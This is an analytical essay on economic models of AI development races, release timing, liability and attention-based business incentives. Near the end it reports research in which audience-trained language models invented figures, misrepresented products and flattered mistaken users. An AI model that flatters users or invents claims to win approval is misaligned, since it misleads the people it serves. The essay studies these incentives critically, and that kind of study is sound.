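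If *g* is 0.5, the pool grows by half of what the firms spend. Each firm's share of the pool equals its share of the spending, so each firm gets back half of its own spending through growth. Each dollar of spending therefore effectively costs the firm 50 cents, and two firms spend twice as much as they would if the pool were fixed.

| Pool | Each firm's effort | Final pool | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
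| Fixed at 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Grows to 150 whatever the firms do | 37.5 | 150 | 37.5 |
| 100 plus half of total effort | 50 | 150 | 25 |

In the last case, the market is 50 per cent larger, but each firm makes the same profit as before. Growth has made their effort less wasteful, since half of it now comes back as a bigger market. But it hasn't slowed them down, and if the effort comes out of safety, they now take twice as much from safety. Corchón shows more generally that identical firms put in more effort when the pool is larger to begin with and when their effort adds more to it.

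Each improvement to a product may bring in fewer new users than the last. Chung studied contests where the shared prize grows with effort but at a declining rate. In his main model, the players always put in more effort than is best for them as a group. This happens because, at the group's best level, a little more effort by one player hardly changes the total profit but increases that player's share.

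In one of Chung's examples, with its numbers multiplied by 100, the players would make the largest combined profit, 100, by spending a total of 100 to create a pool of 200. When two players compete, they spend a total of 225. The pool grows to 300, but their combined profit falls to 75. With five players, it falls to 36.

Competitors can also do too little. If shares depend only weakly on effort, a firm gains few users by working harder and shares any growth with its rivals. This could apply to safety work that makes people trust AI in general. Suppose such work costs a firm 1 and raises the pool by 1.5, but doesn't change anyone's share. If two firms split the market equally, the firm that did the work would get back only 0.75, so it wouldn't do it, even though the two together would profit. A developer could therefore spend too much on features that take users from rivals and too little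 on safety that would help the whole market.

These calculations include only the firms' profits, but customers may gain a great deal from the effort that the firms would rather avoid. Chung gives the example of American airlines under price regulation, which competed by offering lavish service that reduced their profits but that passengers enjoyed. Similarly, a race to build better assistants can be bad for developers and good for most users, unless the harm from weaker safety outweighs the benefit of better products.

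*Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) argues that a larger pool can sometimes reduce the effort competitors put into winning a share of it. Its main application is lobbyists competing for public funds. An AI developer might respond similarly if it mainly needs enough revenue to pay for its next model and cares less about earning more, but a developer that wants to grow as much as possible would not.

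### A race with sales along the way

The contests described so far happen only once, but developers sell their current models while working on the next ones. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with both these sales and a final prize.

In each round of development, two firms each choose whether to follow safety precautions, at a cost *c*, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. The firms divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe firm gets caught with probability *p* and sells nothing in that round. The race takes *W* rounds at the safe speed, and the first firm to finish wins a prize *B*. If they finish together, they split it.

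In a single round with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no chance that an unsafe firm is caught, two safe firms get 2 each from the market and pay 1 for safety, so each earns 1. Two unsafe firms also get 2 each but pay nothing for safety, so each earns 2. If only one firm is unsafe, its higher speed gives it 60 per cent of the market, or 2.4. Its safe rival gets 1.6 and earns 0.6 after paying for safety.

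As in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm in this round earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does. Players in a prisoner's dilemma end up worse off than if they had all cooperated, but these firms end up better off, because both save the cost of safety and still split the market equally. Skipping safety is therefore a problem only if something other than the firms' profits matters.

The chance of getting caught, *p*, doesn't turn it into a dilemma either. A firm with a safe rival earns more by skipping safety while *p* is below about 0.58. If the rival is unsafe, that threshold drops to about 0.43, because a safe firm takes the whole market whenever its unsafe rival gets caught. Two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones until *p* reaches about 0.71. So with these numbers, whenever a firm would skip safety regardless of its rival's choice, both firms are better off skipping it than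 if both were safe.

The problem comes from harm that the round's payoffs leave out. The firms have no reason to change if unsafe products hurt only outsiders, but the round can become a prisoner's dilemma if one firm's unsafe product also hurts the other firm. For instance, an accident with one assistant might make the public distrust all of them. The second row of the table adds a harm of this kind, which isn't part of the original model.

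| | Both safe | Both unsafe | Lone unsafe firm | Its safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and safety costs only | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Each unsafe firm also costs both firms 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

*Earnings per firm in one round, with no chance of getting caught*

In the second row, each firm still does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does, but now both earn 0 instead of 1. Firms in this position have a reason to ask for common safety rules. In the first row, firms would oppose the same rules, even if their products seriously harmed other people.

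In this model, a larger market could also encourage caution. Suppose the market doubles to 8 and safety still costs 1. Two safe firms then earn 3 each, and a lone unsafe firm that doesn't get caught earns 4.8. Skipping safety now pays only if *p* is below 0.375, compared with 0.58 before, because the firm saves the same amount on safety but loses twice as much revenue if it gets caught. This effect depends on customers or regulators catching unsafe firms reasonably often, and on safety costs growing more slowly than sales.

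### Sales compared with the final prize

Han and colleagues add a risk of disaster over the whole race. A firm that skips safety throughout has some probability of losing everything it has earned, including the prize, and one that skips safety half the time faces half that risk.

The prize matters less the more rounds it takes to win. In the paper's main examples, the prize, *B*, is 10,000. That is worth 100 per round over 100 rounds, far more than the market's 4, but only 0.01 per round over a million rounds. The table shows a firm's average earnings per round when the disaster risk is 60 per cent and unsafe firms don't otherwise get caught.

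| | 100 rounds | 2,500 rounds | 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize per round | 100 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Both safe | 51 | 3 | 1.01 |
| Both unsafe | 31 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Lone unsafe firm | 61 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Its safe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

*Calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas*

The shortest race is a prisoner's dilemma even if no one else is harmed. Each firm does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does, but when both skip it, each earns 31 instead of 51. In the longest race, a firm with a safe rival earns slightly less by skipping safety than by staying safe, so two safe firms have no reason to change. A firm whose rival skips safety would still earn more by skipping it too.

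A race can count as short because the finish is near or because the prize is large. Suppose developers share a market of $100 billion a year and the final prize is worth $1 trillion. Spread over a five-year race, the prize comes to $200 billion a year, twice the market's sales. Over fifty years, it comes to $20 billion a year, a fifth of sales. Han and colleagues don't discount future money; doing so would make a distant prize count for even less. Gan's prize race, which leaves out sales altogether, is at the opposite extreme.

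To find out which behaviour would spread, Han and colleagues modelled a population of firms that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some firms are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Experimenters have since run versions of the race with human players (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026) and with language models as well (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

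| What happens | Disaster risk in a very short race | Disaster risk in a very long race |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping safety pays against a rival that is always safe | below 67% | below 58% |
| Firms earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | above 33% | above 50% |
| Always-safe firms tend to replace unsafe ones | above 78% | above 64% |
| Conditionally safe firms tend to replace unsafe ones | above 78% | above 25% |

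*For s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0*

The biggest difference is in the last row. A conditionally safe firm loses ground to an unsafe rival in the first round and then matches it. In a long race, one bad round hardly matters, so a firm can start out safe and see what its rival does, but in a short race, the unsafe firm's early lead wins it the whole prize. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm one step behind gets nothing. If a firm that was slightly late lost only part of the prize, starting out safe would be less risky.

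When the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, firms in a short race would earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour tends to spread. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. With five firms instead of two, it extends up to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm, which then wins the race. Below 33 per cent, firms earn more if they are all unsafe, and Han and colleagues argue that safety rules would reduce welfare.

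In long races, firms can choose safety even when they would all earn more by taking risks. If the disaster risk is 40 per cent, two unsafe firms earn 1.2 each per round and two safe firms earn about 1 each, but conditionally safe firms tend to displace unsafe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement in such cases.

This advice follows only if firms' earnings are a good measure of welfare, since the paper defines social welfare as the average payoff of the firms in the race. The model is therefore a better guide to what firms will do than to what a government should want them to do. At a 40 per cent risk, skipping safety gains each firm only 0.2 per round. If the harm to outsiders is greater than that, people as a whole are worse off, and the conditionally safe firms were right to be careful. The same objection applies to the argument against safety rules in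 short races when the risk is low.

Sharing the damage among the firms doesn't solve this problem. In a version of the model where an unsafe firm's disaster also wipes out its safe rival's earnings, conditionally safe firms in a long race spread only if the risk of disaster is above 50 per cent, instead of 25 per cent. A safe firm pays for its precautions and can still lose its earnings through its rival's carelessness, so it has less reason to take them.

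Catching unsafe firms works much better in long races than in short ones. If unsafe firms get caught half the time, always-safe firms tend to take over a long race even when there is no disaster risk. In a short race, a firm that gets caught loses that round's sales but not the prize, so even a firm that gets caught every time can come out ahead. To prevent this, a government would need the power to delay an unsafe firm or keep it from taking the prize, and fines based on current sales might not be enough.

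All the disaster risks in the table are very high for a commercial decision. A firm with a 20 per cent chance of losing everything would still tend to skip safety in a short race, or in a long one if it rarely got caught. If the risk to a developer's own business is only a few per cent, the model gives little reason to expect that fear of ruin will make developers act safely. They would also need pressure from customers, courts or regulators.

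### When some firms have more rivals than others

Han and colleagues assume that any firm could race any other, but some companies compete in many markets and others in only one or two. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, where each firm competes only with the firms it is linked to. Each firm adds up its earnings from all its races and sometimes copies a more successful neighbour.

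Giving every firm the same small number of rivals made almost no difference. But when a few firms, called hubs, had far more rivals than the rest, unsafe behaviour in short races became less common across most of the dilemma zone. It didn't disappear, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still saw a need for rules in short races. In long races, these unequal networks led more firms to take risks where doing so raised their earnings, and sometimes where it lowered them.

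A likely explanation for the short races is that other firms copy the hubs. Suppose the disaster risk is 50 per cent and unsafe firms get caught half the time, as in some of the simulations. In a 100-round race, an unsafe hub earns about 76 per round from each safe neighbour. But when its neighbours see this success and become unsafe too, it earns only about 38 from each. A safe hub with safe neighbours earns 51 from each. A hub loses more by setting a bad example than a smaller firm would, because it has more neighbours to influence.

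Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some firms stay safe whatever happened, starting with the hubs, the firms with the most links. In short races, safety rose sharply as the hubs were made safe, then levelled off as less connected firms were added. In long races, making only the largest hub safe, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make every other firm safe, even when the firms would have earned more by taking risks. A regulator that could supervise only a few companies would therefore do best to start with the most connected ones.

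The hubs' influence depends on earning more by competing in more places. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of links, the results were again much like those for firms with equal numbers of rivals. A real company that competes in many markets also has to pay for staff and products in each, so its advantage is probably somewhere between those in the two versions of the model.

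The networks also had about a thousand firms, with four links each on average. Only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models, and most of them compete directly with all the others. This market is closer to Han and colleagues' original model, where the dilemma is at its worst. Google may be a partial exception, since it also competes in search, phones and cloud computing, but this would help only if its rivals copied its safety practices as well as its products.

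## When a lasting first-mover advantage makes early release pay

In a basic share contest, a firm that releases late can still win half the market by working as hard as its rival. That changes if the first product keeps some users for good, perhaps because of switching costs or because their use helps the developer improve it. A late firm then earns less for as long as the advantage lasts, so releasing a product early may be worthwhile even at an expected loss. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out in *AI Safety and Competition* how strong the advantage has to be for early release to be worthwhile.

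### Two firms and two release dates

In the model, two equal firms have each developed a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product stays on sale, but an unsafe one causes a disaster in the period it is released, and its maker then withdraws it.

One unit of money is the profit a safe product earns in one period if its maker has no competitors. The table lists the model's terms, with invented values for a first example.

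| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Chance that a product is unsafe | 0.2 |
| *L* | Liability: what a firm pays if it alone serves the market and its product is unsafe | 4.5 |
| *β* | Precision: the chance that testing detects an unsafe product | 1 |
| *ρ* | Correlation between the two firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0.5 |
| *δ* | Weight of second-period profit compared with first-period profit | 1 |
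| *k* | Share that an early entrant keeps after a rival arrives, above one-half | varies |

Tests never flag a safe product as unsafe. If both firms release at the same time, each serves half the market, so it earns half the profit if its product is safe and pays half the liability if it isn't.

### When being first is worth a loss

If tests are perfect, a firm that waits gives up one period of sales but avoids all risk of a disaster. A firm with no rival on the market that releases now expects to earn (1 − *λ*) − *λL* in the first period. In the example this is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.10, so the firm would wait.

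Now suppose the early firm has a rival that waits. Releasing first makes a difference in the second period only if both products are safe, in which case the early firm gets a share *k* of the market instead of half. If the early firm's product is unsafe, the firm has already withdrawn it. If only the rival's product is unsafe, testing keeps it off the market, and the early firm would have had every customer anyway.

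The chance that both are safe is (1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*), which is the chance that one firm's product is safe times the chance that its rival's is too, given that the first one is. In the example this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The gain from pre-emption, meaning from getting in before the rival, is therefore

*δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*)(*k* − ½) = 0.72(*k* − ½).

A firm releases early against a waiting rival if this gain is larger than the loss of 0.10.

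If the rival is releasing now, the gain from joining it is the same as when the rival waits, because the firm will have half the later market instead of 1 − *k*. But the two firms split the first period's customers, so each expects to lose only 0.05. Early release is therefore more attractive when the rival also releases early.

| *k* | Gain from pre-emption | Both release | Both wait | Lone early firm | Its waiting rival |
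|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.144 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| 0.55 | 0.036 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.376 | 0.404 |

*Expected profit per firm over both periods, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas*

At *k* = 0.70, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and each earns 0.39 instead of the 0.44 it would earn if both waited. The gain from releasing first is pure business stealing, because *k* affects only how the firms divide second-period profit, not the total.

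At *k* = 0.55, both firms wait. A firm that released early alone would lose 0.10 and gain only 0.036, and a firm would do better to finish testing even if its rival had already released.

At *k* = 0.60, each firm wants to match its rival, so both waiting and both releasing are equilibria, although both firms would be better off if both waited. Choi and colleagues call early release here a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. With these numbers, a firm releases if it thinks there is more than a 56 per cent chance that its rival will. At *k* = 0.63, a 13 per cent chance is enough, so a rumour about a competitor's launch could start the race.

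The distinction matters for voluntary agreements. Two firms that promise each other to wait have no reason to break the promise at *k* = 0.60, but at *k* = 0.70 each would gain by breaking it unless there were a penalty. One possible penalty is permanent racing afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace because each knows that any breach will set this off. Suppose the firms in the example play the same game with each new generation of products. A firm that breaks the agreement at *k* = 0.70 gains 0.044 once and loses 0.05 in every later generation, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it values each generation at least about half as much as the one before. This assumes that the firms start every generation as equals, which is doubtful if early entrants keep their users.

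When there are only two possible release dates, a firm has to release a whole period early to get ahead. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, lets firms choose any date, and even a small advantage can then bring release forward. Suppose a product reaches 63 per cent of its best possible quality in its first year of development, and firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year. By Qi's formulas, a firm with no rival releases after 29 months. With a rival, the first release comes after about 13 months if the early firm keeps 55 per cent of the market, 9 months if it keeps 60 per cent, and 5 months if it keeps 70 per cent. Qi concludes that both firms release at the earlier date, but the same formulas imply that the second firm would do better to wait until month 29.

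Because the firms in this calculation bear no losses from harm, each loses almost nothing by moving a little ahead of its rival. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms risk losing *L* whenever they skip testing, so a small advantage isn't enough to make them skip it.

### Why similar products make the race worse

Suppose the early entrant keeps 65 per cent of the market and everything else in the example stays the same. If the two firms' risks are independent, the gain from pre-emption is 0.096, just below the loss of 0.10, so both firms can wait. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 0.108, so both release.

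Being first is valuable only if a safe rival enters the market later. That is more likely when the products are similar, because a firm whose own product is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and expect to share the market. If the risks are independent, the rival is more likely to fail its tests and leave the firm with the whole market.

Choi and colleagues think that AI products are similar, because developers use much the same methods and adapt many products from a few underlying models. If they are right, a government could ease the race by supporting research into different kinds of system. This would take a long time, and the effect in the example is modest. Going from independent to perfectly correlated risks raises the gain from pre-emption by a quarter, while raising *k* from 0.60 to 0.70 doubles it.

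### Waiting for a rival to go first

If tests are imprecise, firms can also release products later than is good for them. A release shows whether a product is safe, and if the two firms' products are similar, the rival learns a great deal about its own. Each firm may then wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first.

Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe (*ρ* = 1), there is a 25 per cent chance that they are unsafe, and tests detect danger 75 per cent of the time. *L* is still 4.5, both periods count equally, and an early entrant keeps 60 per cent of the market.

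- If both firms release early, each expects 0.19.
- If only one does, it expects 0.08 and its rival expects 0.30.
- If neither does, each expects 0.13.

A firm is better off waiting, whatever its rival does. But the two firms would make a combined 0.375 if at least one released early, compared with 0.26 if both waited.

Waiting works badly here because each firm tests privately. If both products are unsafe, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the two tests misses the problem and a firm releases its product in the second period. If the firms shared their results, they would release only when both tests missed it, about 6 per cent of the time. Their combined profit from waiting would then rise to 0.68, well above their profit from an early release. Choi and colleagues don't consider this option, but in this example the firms' problem is that they keep their test results secret,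 and sharing them would solve it more profitably than releasing early.

The firms' choices depend on how likely the products are to be unsafe. With the other numbers unchanged, both release early if the risk is below 21 per cent. Between 21 and 24 per cent, one releases and the other watches. The firms as a group lose nothing by this, because a second release would teach them nothing new. Between 24 and 28 per cent, neither releases, although the firms together would gain if one did. Above 28 per cent, neither releases, and waiting is also best for them as a group.

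Better tests can lead firms to release too early instead of too late. They make waiting more profitable for the two firms combined, but each firm can still gain by releasing first. When the products share all their risks and the two periods count equally, the change happens when tests detect a fraction 1/√(2*k*) of unsafe products, where *k* is the share of the market that an early entrant keeps. If that share is 60 per cent, firms may release too late when tests detect less than 91 per cent of unsafe products, and too early when tests detect more. If it is 70 per cent, the threshold is 85 per cent.

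Firms may also hold back when their risks are unrelated and they have nothing to learn from each other, because each might hope that its rival will release an unsafe product, withdraw it, and leave the whole market free. Choi and colleagues find this behaviour when products are more likely than not to be unsafe. Their general results for partly similar products and imperfect tests all assume this level of risk, because they set liability equal to one period's profit. With that liability, a release loses money in the first period only if the risk is above 50 per cent. As the risk rises above that level, firms in the model first race to release, then wait too much. Above about 73 per cent, the distortion disappears because no firm wants to release early. The order of these outcomes may be informative, but the percentages are far too high to describe ordinary AI products.

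In Choi and colleagues' model, a rival's disaster makes firms more cautious, since a firm with a similar product may cancel its own release. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not slow the competitors in a race for AGI. The predictions differ because a firm that stays out in the model neither gains nor loses anything, while Tan assumes that coming second in a race for AGI is itself close to ruin.

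### Why the right liability is not enough

A firm that pays for only part of the harm it causes will take too many risks. But it also receives only part of the benefit it creates, since customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. This makes the firm too cautious, which can cancel out the excessive risk-taking.

Let *D* be the total harm to society from an unsafe product, including what the firm pays, and let *C* be the benefit that customers get from a safe product beyond its price. Both use the same unit as before, the firm's profit. Society gains (1 − *λ*)(1 + *C*) from a release and loses *λD*, while a firm on its own gains 1 − *λ* and loses *λL*. The firm's gains and losses are in the same proportion as society's if

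*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

For instance, if customers gain as much as the firm does (*C* = 1), the firm should pay for half the harm. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some products that would do more good than harm. If customers gain three times as much as the firm, it should pay for only a quarter of the harm.

With *C* = 1 and *D* = 9, the liability of 4.5 in the first example makes a firm weigh harm against benefit correctly. Releasing early would make society worse off by 0.20, and a firm without a rival would wait. But at *k* = 0.70, two competing firms both release early, because the liability doesn't remove the gain from taking a rival's business.

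A higher liability could outweigh the gain from pre-emption. In the example, both firms are sure to wait if *L* is above 4.72 when *k* is 0.60, 5.44 when *k* is 0.70, and 6.88 when *k* is 0.90. These amounts are all less than the total harm, but to set the right one, a court or legislature would have to know how many users an early entrant keeps and how similar the products are. Charging for all the harm could prevent a release that benefits society. At a 15 per cent risk with *k* = 0.70, society would gain from an early release, but two firms that each had to pay the full 9 would both wait.

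When tests are imprecise, firms' reluctance to go first can make up for liability that is too low. In the example where both firms wait for the other, with *C* = 1, an early release is good for society only if the harm *D* is below about 10.7. If the harm would be 20 and the firms are liable for only 4.5, waiting is better for society, even though the full harm is not why the firms wait. Choi and colleagues find more generally that waiting is best for society when the possible harm is very large, unless second-period results count for much more than first-period ones.

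They propose setting liability by the rule, then reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between products. They think direct regulation of risky releases may be necessary because governments have few ways to reduce either. Qi likewise finds that a charge equal to the harm leaves firms with a reason to pre-empt each other, but a minimum standard before release can remove that reason.

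Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would lead firms to release worse products, because they would hurry to declare them finished and couldn't improve them during the review. This doesn't seem to follow from the model. An equal delay for both firms reduces every possible profit in the same proportion, so it gives neither a reason to finish earlier. The delay would still be wasteful if nobody used it to test or improve the product.

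### If a product cannot be withdrawn

In Choi and colleagues' model, a disaster ends when the firm withdraws its product. Some harms would continue after that, such as those from stolen data or from a model that people have already copied. How continuing harm affects the race depends on who pays for it. In the first example, if an unsafe product kept causing harm in the second period and its maker had to pay again, neither firm would release early, however large *k* was. If the maker's liability stayed at 4.5 and other people bore the extra harm, the firms would race as before and do more damage.

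This is a problem for one of Choi and colleagues' own proposals. They suggest that governments support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because cheap alternatives would weaken the first-mover advantage. The policy might make a race less likely, but it might also make an unsafe release harder to undo, because a developer cannot recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

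The model also assumes that one period is long enough to show whether a product is safe. If problems take years to appear, the early firm's product may seem safe, so the firm keeps its extra users and its rival copies a dangerous design.

Developers can also release a product in stages. Anthropic did this in April 2026, restricting access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer whose system could help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. Defenders have to build and test a repair, while attackers only need a working exploit, so giving both sides the system at once speeds up the attackers more. Giving it to defenders first reverses this, and the developer in the model chooses to do so in 80 to 95 per cent of simulated cases. But the paper used language models to estimate its inputs, and its developer has no competitor,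 so the result doesn't show what a firm would do with a rival close behind.

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments should choose liability and the length of early access together, rather than apply a single liability rule to every release. A longer period of protected access generally calls for higher liability, but a shorter period and lower liability can be justified when everyone else loses a lot by waiting. Staged access might also reduce the pressure to release before rivals, if a firm can start winning loyal customers while it is still testing.

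### Prices and unequal firms

In the main model, two firms split the profit that one would earn alone, but real competitors would probably cut prices. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues let competition reduce the firms' total profit slightly and benefit customers by more than the firms lose. This gives the firms less reason to release early, both individually and jointly. When the first-mover advantage is fairly large relative to the risk, races to the bottom occur under a wider range of conditions, because early release becomes bad for the firms jointly while each is still tempted by it. When the advantage is smaller, races driven by fear of missing out become rarer, and firms wait for each other more in some conditions and less in others.

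Larger price cuts can stop the race. In the first example with *k* = 0.70, suppose profit per customer falls by 10 per cent when two firms are on the market. Both still release early, and each earns 0.31 when it could have earned 0.40 if both had waited. If profit per customer falls by 20 per cent, only one firm releases early. If it falls by more than about 31 per cent, both wait, because a bigger share of the later market is no longer worth the risk. Differences between products could have a similar effect, because a late firm can still attract users who prefer its product, which makes *k* smaller.

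When the two firms are not equal, a liability rule that works for a company with money to lose can fail because its competitor has little. Suppose one firm is a start-up that would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than 3. Its expected profit from releasing in the first period, with no rival on the market, is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, so it releases at once. At *k* = 0.60, its larger rival would have been willing to wait if the start-up had waited, but now does better to release too.

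The firms in this model choose only when to release a product, and can't reduce the risk that it is unsafe by spending more on it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying safety investment next. An early entrant's advantage could raise or lower that investment. A firm in a hurry has less time to make its product safe, but a firm that expects to keep its customers for years has more to lose if it has to withdraw the product.

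## The case that competition for attention changes what the product does

The attention view is about the product itself, whereas the prize-race and share-contest models are mostly about release dates and safety effort. An assistant can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or keep them talking longer than they need, and its developer may profit from both.

### Why time is scarcer than users

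User numbers can keep growing after everyone who wants an assistant has one, because people can use several (multi-homing), but each person's time is limited. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 28,800 minutes a month, however many assistants they install.

Developers are nowhere near that limit yet. The 215 minutes a month that Huang reported for ChatGPT users is about 7 minutes a day, or less than 1 per cent of waking time. For now, an assistant can gain time without taking any from another assistant, though that time still comes out of something else, such as work, television or conversations with other people.

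Users' time also limits some products more than others. Someone chatting with an assistant has to be present, but a programmer can give an AI system a task and leave it running overnight. Developers that sell this kind of unattended work compete for customers' budgets more than for their attention.

### What one more hour of use is worth

How much a developer gains from extra use depends on who pays and for what. Suppose an hour of chat contains 30 replies and costs the developer 5 cents in computing. In an hour spent shopping, 10 of the replies carry an ad, users click one ad in 100, and each click brings in $3. These figures are invented, although OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

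| How the developer gets paid | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Payment per use, at three times the cost | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| Advertising, in an hour spent shopping | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Advertising, in an hour on a topic without advertisements | 0 | 5 | −5 |

*Cents per extra hour of use*

On these figures, the most profitable subscriber pays every month and hardly uses the product, but people tend to cancel subscriptions they don't use. If a subscriber brings in $10 a month after costs, an extra hour of use pays for itself if it raises the chance of renewal by half a percentage point. A developer that sells subscriptions therefore wants people to use the product enough to renew, and may limit use beyond that.

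When customers pay per use, a developer earns more if its product gives longer answers or takes more steps than a task needs, whether or not anyone reads the output. Business customers can see the extra charges on their bills, which makes it easier for them to object or switch to another developer.

Advertising revenue depends on the topic of a conversation as well as its length. Qazinform reports that advertisers on ChatGPT can pay for impressions or for clicks. If they pay for impressions, every extra reply with an advertisement brings in money, even if the user never buys anything. If they pay for clicks, an assistant that finds a shopper the right product in two replies may earn as much as one that takes ten.

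The average hour on ChatGPT earns far less than the shopping hour in the table. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Spread over about 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 83 cents per user per year, or roughly 2 cents an hour at 215 minutes a month. Many of those users see no ads, so the figure is higher for those who do. Still, advertising so far gives OpenAI only a weak reason to prolong the average conversation. That reason will get stronger if OpenAI shows more ads or charges more for them.

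### How a measure can change a product

Developers can't directly observe whether an answer helped someone, but they can see whether the user clicked a thumbs-up button, kept talking or came back the next day. They can then train a model to do better on these measures, or test several versions and release the one that does best. This goes wrong when users approve of answers that are bad for them.

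Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant on 100 conversations each. In 90 of them, the versions give the same answers, and users approve of 72. In the other 10, the user is mistaken about something. The candid version points out the mistake, and 4 of the 10 users approve. The agreeable version goes along with it, and 8 approve. The agreeable version wins the test by 80 to 76, although it gave the worse answer in every conversation where the two differed. A developer that chooses each update this way could end up with a very agreeable product without intending to.

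Competition gives the developer more reason to choose the agreeable version, since it may lose users to a rival that has done so. If both choose it, people who are mistaken get worse answers from both.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

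For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models that wrote the messages in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned only from the messages that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning it produced before writing them. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

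The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** choices won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** choices won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Invented figures | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
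| Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** choices won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Invented figures | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

*Choices won against the untrained model, and share of messages with each problem before and after training*

A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Across both training methods, problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were both for Llama on social media, where it invented fewer figures after training but was still chosen more often. El and Zou call invented figures "disinformation", a broad name for a test that only detects numbers missing from the source.

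The paper's best-known results pair gains in sales, votes and engagement with increases in harm, but only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. The gains are measured in percentage points above an even split of the choices. On social media, a 7.5-point gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. In sales, the paper pairs a 6.3-point gain with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, but the Llama model that made that gain misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. The 14.0 per cent increase comes from the other Llama model, which gained 5.9 points. In elections, the paper pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populism, both of which come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points.

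Some of these percentages also describe small numbers of messages. The 14.0 per cent increase is from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27, and the 188.6 per cent increase is from 17 posts with invented figures to 49.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased, by averages of 18 and 19 per cent. Invented figures in the elections didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The evidence is therefore strongest for exaggerated sales pitches and populist campaigning.

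### What a simulated audience can show

The simulated customers predicted people's first impressions well in the one case El and Zou checked. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The simulated audience was odd, with members such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so the close match is reassuring.

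But neither the people nor the simulated customers received a product. Someone who buys a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims, which could reduce the harm. The experiment is a better guide to situations where people never find out that a claim was invented, such as when they read a social media post once.

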